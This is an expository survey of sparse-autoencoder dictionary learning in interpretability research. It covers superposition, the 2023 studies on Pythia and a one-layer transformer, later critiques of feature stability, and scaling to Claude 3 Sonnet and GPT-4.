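# Dictionary learning in mechanistic interpretability: from "Towards Monosemanticity" to "Scaling Monosemanticity"

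## Why researchers looked for features instead of neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers split the network into parts, work out what each part does and trace how the parts affect one another, roughly as an engineer reverse engineers a program without its source code. Dictionary learning is a method for finding suitable parts. Between September 2023 and June 2024, three groups applied it to language models using an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, starting with small models and moving on to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

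Researchers start from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. At any one point in the model, these numbers form a vector. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an MLP layer made up of neurons, and each neuron is one coordinate of that layer's activation vector. The space of possible vectors is too large to survey directly, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that researchers can search or understand such a space only if it breaks up into components that make sense on their own.

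Neurons are the obvious units to interpret in a neural network, but some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons that respond to a single thing are called monosemantic. In the image classifier InceptionV1, some neurons detect curves and little else, while another responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about the input. Its connections to other neurons are also hard to interpret, since a strong weight from it to a later neuron could concern the Korean text, the citations or both.

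### Superposition

The most widely accepted explanation of polysemantic neurons comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). The paper starts from the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Older work on word vectors had suggested this, because subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". A direction that represents one concept is called a feature. A neuron's axis is one of infinitely many possible directions, and a feature need not line up with it.

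Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, when one feature is active, the others look slightly active as well, which is called interference.

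For example, a plane has two dimensions but can represent three features whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are vectors of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is 2d₁. We can read the features back by taking the dot product of this vector with each direction, which gives (2, −1, −1), and then replacing negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is (2, 0, 0), which matches the original feature strengths exactly.

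If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is d₁ + d₂. Its dot products with the three directions are (0.5, 0.5, −1), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The readout identifies the right features, but at half their true strengths. If all three features are active at strength 1, the directions cancel, so the activation vector is zero and the information is lost.

This is why superposition needs sparsity, meaning that each feature is inactive on most inputs. If each of the three features is independently active on half of all inputs, then four in seven of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, and the readout is usually wrong. If each is active on one input in a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. Language plausibly has many such rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information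 about people with only a modest public presence, including Elhage and colleagues themselves, and that such people presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using tiny networks and artificial data with known features. Each network compressed a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions, then tried to reconstruct the list through a final ReLU. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the number of features stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions.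 At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

In a further experiment, networks computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared alongside monosemantic ones, and in the sparsest setting every neuron was highly polysemantic. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the basic results. This work established that sparse features can produce polysemantic neurons in toy networks, but the evidence for real networks in 2022 was circumstantial. The toy models reproduced the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons that people had already seen in real networks, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear"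 what else would carry over.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which sparse regularization or noise incidentally produces polysemantic neurons. Anthropic found another cause when it tried to eliminate superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed three strategies: building models without superposition, searching for feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two by changing the model just enough to make the later search easier. The first seemed the tidiest, though it would probably reduce performance, and Anthropic spent considerable time on it. The team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

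Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A but is left with three equally likely tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, two equally likely tokens always remain, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features. Language models train on this same kind of loss, so the team concluded that architectural changes would not make them fully monosemantic.

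That left the search after training. Dictionary learning is the general name for it: given many data vectors, find a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder is a cheap way of doing this. It is a network with one hidden layer, and it learns to copy activation vectors from its input to its output while keeping few hidden units active. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f:

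f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate copy of the vector, written x̂:

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights. Each column of D has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature. D has more columns than x has coordinates, so there can be more features than dimensions. The vector b is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The vector c holds one adjustment per feature, and a negative value keeps weak signals from activating the feature. If b and c are zero, and the columns of D and the rows of E are both the three directions in the plane, the encoder performs exactly the readout of the worked example.

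Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the n nonnegative feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ chosen by the researcher. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The columns of D need a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same loss with a network that has fewer parameters, because its decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix.

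The loss does not measure whether the learned directions correspond to concepts, so researchers have to check this afterwards. Much of the later argument is about how to check it.

Some algorithms are more powerful than an autoencoder, which computes feature strengths in a single pass of dot products. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, that pass finds each at only half its strength, while a method that searches for the smallest non-negative strengths that rebuild the vector exactly would find (1, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues still preferred the autoencoder because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder closely resembles the model's own MLP layers.

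### Dictionary learning before 2023

The loss is much older than large language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why some cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They looked for a set of basic patterns that could rebuild small patches of natural-scene photographs, minimising the squared error plus a penalty on spread-out activity. One penalty they tried was the L1 sum. The resulting patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like those the cells respond to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the work to the case that matters for superposition, where there are more patterns than dimensions. The neuroscientists treated neurons as the sparse code for an image, whereas interpretability researchers treat neurons as a dense signal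 and look for the sparse code hidden in it.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method to transformers. Earlier researchers had split the vector of the word "apple" into parts such as "fruit", "dessert" and "mobile&IT". A transformer's vector for a word also depends on the sentence around it, and Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for such vectors from all twelve layers of BERT, a language model from Google. One direction in the dictionary tracks the word "left" in the sense of departing. At the bottom layer it responds equally to every use of the word. By layer 4 its strength alone separates the verb from the other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, slightly above the 96.3% of a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech, even though the dictionary was learned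 without labels. This is one hand-picked direction for one word, so it is weak evidence about the typical entry in the dictionary.

The immediate forerunner of the 2023 studies was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022), an interim report that the AI safety company Conjecture published in December 2022, three months after the toy models paper. The researchers generated artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on them. They were slightly surprised that it recovered almost all the true features, even with a dictionary several times too large, as long as the sparsity coefficient λ was within a range of nearly one order of magnitude. If λ was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input well and still learn the wrong features. A small reconstruction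 error therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right features, and researchers cannot check this directly in a real model because its true features are unknown.

In the same report, the team also tried the method on a small language model, but the diagnostics looked so different from those for the artificial data that they could not tell whether it had worked. They very tentatively estimated that the model, which had 256 dimensions, contained more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing this number because many readers had taken it too seriously, and he suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough. He also noted that the L1 penalty in the loss should make the estimated feature strengths systematically too low. A reader illustrated this with a single feature that has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus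 the feature's strength, it is lowest when the strength is 1.5.

### Enumerative safety

Much of the motivation for this work was safety. Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and researchers worried about what a model might do on the others. Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could go through a complete list of a model's features and try to establish that certain kinds of mechanism do not exist anywhere in the model, including dangerous ones nobody had thought to test for. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety.

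A crude version of this plan, declaring a model safe if it has no "deception" feature, cannot work because any model that knows much about the world has to represent deception in order to read a novel or a court report. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, meaning groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Supporting that claim would require knowing how the features interact as well as having a list of them. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, who led much of this research at Anthropic, described the plan as "a vague, highly speculative idea" that would need solutions both to superposition and to the problem of scale.

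Enumerating features also assumes that everything important in the model is a feature people can interpret, which does not follow from superposition. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way. Some directions might have no meaning outside the computation, like a program's loop counter. A list of features can also grow without becoming more faithful to the model. If a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, a large enough dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each combination, and hide the simpler scheme.

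The essay's deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, through how it is disposed to act, without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no feature for the rule itself. If a dangerous tendency arose in the same way, a complete list of features would not include it.

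## Two 2023 studies on small language models

Cunningham and colleagues published their study in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs in October. Both groups trained sparse autoencoders on small language models, then checked whether the resulting features were interpretable and whether they affected the models' predictions. The groups studied different parts of the transformer and used different tests.

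### Residual streams in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Its vectors have 512 coordinates in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Training an autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these vectors took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

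To score features in bulk, the team used automated interpretability, a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons earlier that year. GPT-4 receives five text fragments that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten more fragments, five that activate it strongly and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and another scored slightly below zero.

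The main comparison therefore averaged scores over 150 features per method. It compared the autoencoder's features with the residual stream's own coordinates (its nearest equivalent to neurons), random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than all four. By layer 4 ICA had roughly caught up, and in the final layer the autoencoder offered little improvement.

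Cunningham and colleagues gave two possible reasons. Autoencoders might work less well in later layers, or the scoring might fail there because late features are often easiest to describe by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 received no information about that effect. One final-layer feature, which makes a closing parenthesis more likely, fits the second explanation. The team traced it back through features in earlier layers that help activate it.

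A separate experiment tested whether the features affected the model's predictions. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob" as the next word. The researchers ran a second version of the sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place and recorded the feature strengths. They then ran the original sentence, set some of its features to the recorded strengths, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the autoencoder's features required fewer and smaller edits than PCA directions to get equally close. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is better evidence than a description score that the model uses the features in its computation, but it covers only one simple task.

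The features also missed much of the information in the activations. When the team replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many features were dead, meaning they never activated on a large sample of text. When the autoencoder had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to score.

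### Anthropic's one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues had given up on building models without superposition. Instead, they trained an ordinary one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP and decomposed the MLP's activations into features. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is close to linear, so they could calculate which tokens each feature makes more likely.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the paper's analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. It excludes 168 dead features and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

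One feature responds to Arabic script, which is easy to identify independently because Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, gives the script its own blocks. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. The feature misses some Arabic, including the prefix "al-", where a different feature fires. It also usually fires only on the second token when the tokenizer splits a character in two. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the independent measure of Arabic script.

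The researchers then set the feature to zero while the model ran, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued with text that matched the interpretation of the feature as Arabic. The autoencoder had learned only from the MLP activations, not from the model's outputs, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

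No single neuron matches the feature. The team searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread across many neurons, 27 of which have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude. To test whether the feature was specific to one model, the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. A dictionary for that model contained a very similar feature, with an activation correlation of 0.91.

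Bricken and colleagues acknowledged they had picked this example because it was easy to analyse. For a broader test, one of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He examined weak as well as strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest activations are considered. The median score out of 14 was 12 for ranges of feature activation and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not even form a hypothesis.

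That result came from one rater on the team, but features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests, by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude was given a description of a feature or neuron and asked whether it would promote a particular token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, also found many interpretable features in another one-layer model, though more than half of the dictionary's features almost never fired.

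The team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction to estimate how much of the layer the features captured. This preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides relative to setting its activations to zero. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from these percentages, and OpenAI later objected to the measure.

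The one-layer model allowed a more complete account of individual features than Pythia did, from the text that activates a feature to the tokens it promotes. It could not show whether the method works in a deeper network, where a feature's effects pass through further layers. Cunningham and colleagues provided evidence that it does, which Anthropic cited as a reason to expect its own findings to generalise. Cunningham and colleagues also compared autoencoders with PCA and ICA, whereas Anthropic mainly compared them with neurons. Only Anthropic trained a second language model to look for matching features, and only Anthropic repeated the analysis on a model with scrambled weights.

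### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several features in a larger one. They called this feature splitting. Their example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

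One of the three features fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The team saw the reason for this split only after considering the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. Another digit therefore cannot directly follow a single-digit token, and the digit feature gives digits much less weight as the next token. The third feature responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers had not thought to look for these distinctions.

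Features for common words split in the same way. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing split into narrower ones, including one for machine learning that makes the model more likely to predict words such as "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that does the same for "subgroup". Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the pattern is not a simple tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features more coarsely, so choosing the right size would matter less. They also thought it possible that some features form continuous families, so there might be no correct number of features.

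### Features of the model or of its text

An autoencoder might find sensible features even in a model that had learned nothing, because language is full of regularities. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on apparently arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them convincingly. They concluded that the original model had learned richer structure than the text alone could supply.

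In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways and scored 100 features from each autoencoder by testing whether a language model, given a feature's description, could tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when the team gave the model fresh random noise in place of each token.

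Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders are trained to find, since most words are rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen that structure. A feature that fires on one word is also easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting anything the model learned.

These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they first appear to. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, which Heap and colleagues said was consistent with the one-layer result. Features of the random models also tended to respond to one or a few tokens, much as Bricken and colleagues had seen by eye. In trained models, but not random ones, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. The average scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture more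 from trained models than from random ones.

The finding casts more doubt on the first study's comparison with PCA and ICA, which relied on automated scores and included no randomised model. It does not affect the test with Bob and Vanessa, because a model with random weights lacks the behaviour that the test edits.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. One version kept its feature directions fixed at random values, another kept its encoder fixed, and a third let training move each direction only a limited distance from its random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. Good scores, even on a test that edits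 the model, therefore do not prove that an autoencoder has learned the right directions.

However, the third version is less random than it sounds, because its constraint left considerable room for learning. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction can satisfy this and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

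### One true set of features

In the first study, Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction became steadily worse as they strengthened the sparsity penalty, with no sharp bend in the curve that would indicate a natural number of active features. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into smaller parts). To test completeness, they compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature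 added something missing and rose if the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

This shows that small dictionaries leave things out, which is consistent with Anthropic's conjecture because the conjecture concerned an unlimited dictionary. The results on atomicity are harder to reconcile with it. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, and it rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

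The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations, as with the coloured shapes described earlier, because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. A larger dictionary may therefore add more compound features without getting closer to the basic ones. Still, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts do not fully account for the original features. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

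Bricken and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. If a model represented "the" and physics separately, its prediction after "the" in a physics text would add together the words that usually follow "the" and the words common in physics. A combined feature allows a sharper prediction, so the model itself may store the combination. This makes some compound features plausible, but researchers can't use it to determine which ones the model uses and which ones the penalty created.

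The remaining requirement was uniqueness. Bricken and colleagues had matched each feature in one transformer with its closest counterpart in the other and found a median activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a test that should have been easier to pass, keeping the language model and data the same and changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

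The two runs shared 42% of their features for a dictionary of about 32,000 on Pythia-160M, but only 30% for one of 131,000 on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss meaningful features, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use a complete list to show that a model is safe. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a full list of the features the model uses.

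Those low figures come from TopK autoencoders, a later design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active and drops the L1 penalty. The design used in 2023, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, gave more consistent results. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that kind found more than 90% of features in common.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that TopK autoencoders can be consistent too, given suitable training choices. They reached a consistency score of 0.80 on language model activations. This score is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that the runs had in common. They also drew on a theorem that any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem requires a fixed limit on the number of active features, sufficiently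 varied data, and dictionaries in which no two different sparse combinations produce the same vector. Real autoencoders always leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

Song and colleagues tested a TopK autoencoder on toy data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, and it came close to the ideal, with a similarity of 0.97 to the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tried a harder case with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some of them far rarer than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other recent designs recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

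More recently, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features change between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features fired less often, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But as a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, if a model uses a plane for some purpose, two autoencoders may learn different pairs of directions in it.

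The most important features can also be unstable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run of the TopK autoencoder. A few extremely large activations in this model put most of the variance along a single direction, and TopK autoencoders can reconstruct that direction from many different sets of features. The finding involves only about 1% of features, so it is compatible with the broader pattern Gerasimov and colleagues reported.

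The L1 penalty largely prevents the problem, because features that point only partly along the dominant direction need larger strengths to rebuild it and so incur a larger penalty. Across eight models, autoencoders of the 2023 type shared 95–100% of their top 50 features between runs. Delisle and Tan also remedied the problem in TopK autoencoders by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5%, but sharing across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

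## Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The models in the 2023 studies were far smaller than the chatbots in use at the time, and nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on the larger ones. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported results for GPT-4. Both teams found interpretable features, but their dictionaries had large gaps in what they captured.

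### Training on Sonnet

The Anthropic team trained sparse autoencoders on residual stream activations from the middle of Sonnet. These activations have fewer dimensions than those of an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. The text used to produce the activations resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data, but included no images or conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

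The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. To find the best balance, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders and looked for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between compute and results. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law of compute. The best number of features and the best number of steps both rose as power laws, with the number of features rising somewhat faster. The team used these trends to set the length of the largest run and to narrow down its learning rate.

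These curves use the loss from 2023. The team had noticed that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but had little confidence that the loss was the best thing to optimise.

The three final dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of features that were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features, roughly 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times the size.

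### What the features respond to

One feature in the smallest dictionary fired on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire when the team put "rihgt" into an English request for walking directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It did fire on code without any misspelling, such as a division by zero or an instruction to print a message −1 times. The training texts that activated it included array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number and assertions that 1 equals 2.

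Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, but suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error. Setting the feature's activation to unusual values also changed the model's output in ways consistent with this conclusion.

Another feature fired on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" if the code defined "bar" as addition, but not as multiplication. It also fired when "bar" called another function that did the adding. The name is the same in every case, so the feature must depend on what the function does.

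Some features also generalised across languages and to images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was, on average, the most active one on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had never been trained on activations from images. Features for basic code syntax were less general, and those that fired on Python generalised to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one.

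The team chose these examples because they were clear. For four such features, Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the feature's proposed description. Texts that activated a feature strongly almost always matched, but weaker activations were less specific. The bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use when fitting a machine part. Weak activations might reflect Sonnet's uncertainty, a loose association between concepts, or autoencoder errors.

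"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared randomly sampled features with neurons in the MLP layers before the middle of the model, since those layers write to the residual stream and the features might have been copies of their neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in those layers had a correlation above 0.3. Opus also described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text, and it did significantly better on the features. Because the samples were random, this is better evidence than the hand-picked examples, but neurons are a weak baseline, and features from randomised models can also score well on such measures.

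### Which concepts are missing

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. To look for a feature, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then described each feature, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about that concept. This method would miss a borough feature outside the top five, so 60% may be slightly too low.

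In larger dictionaries, some features split into several and others appeared to be new. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For a dictionary with 12 million live features, that is slightly less than one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

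By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were again dead, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. The team also reasoned that if a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an autoencoder to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. With 80 times the features and 80 times the data, training a dictionary for one layer of one model would take more than 6,000 times as much compute.

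The reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But someone who searched the list for a New York City feature would not find one.

### TopK and the GPT-4 autoencoder

OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, collected over 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues changed the autoencoder's design to address two problems in earlier work, shrinkage and dead features.

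Shrinkage, which Sharkey had already noted, is the L1 penalty's tendency to make feature strengths too low. Suppose a feature's true strength is 2, its learned strength is f, and the penalty constant λ is 0.4. Training minimises (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which gives f = 1.8, where the slope −2(2 − f) + 0.4 is zero. The shortfall is λ/2 whatever the true strength, so weak features lose proportionally more, and a feature with a true strength below 0.2 gets a learned strength of zero.

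A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest features, has no such penalty. In the example, it minimises (2 − f)² alone, which gives f = 2. To check that this prevented shrinkage in practice, the team recorded which features were active and then searched for the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the strengths the encoder produced in the older design, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so shrinkage was not the older design's only weakness.

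TopK also lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. But every token then gets exactly k features, no matter how simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in the team's test runs died. Two changes prevented most of this. The team initialized each feature's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, so that each feature began by detecting the direction it would add to the reconstruction. They also added a second loss, which trains a group of dead features, typically 512, to predict the part of the activation vector that the live features failed to reconstruct. Dead features can then become active again, and the added loss increases training compute by only about 10%.

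Only 7% of the GPT-4 autoencoder's features were dead by the same 10-million-token standard that Anthropic used. The autoencoder therefore had about 15 million live features, more than the Sonnet dictionary that was twice its size.

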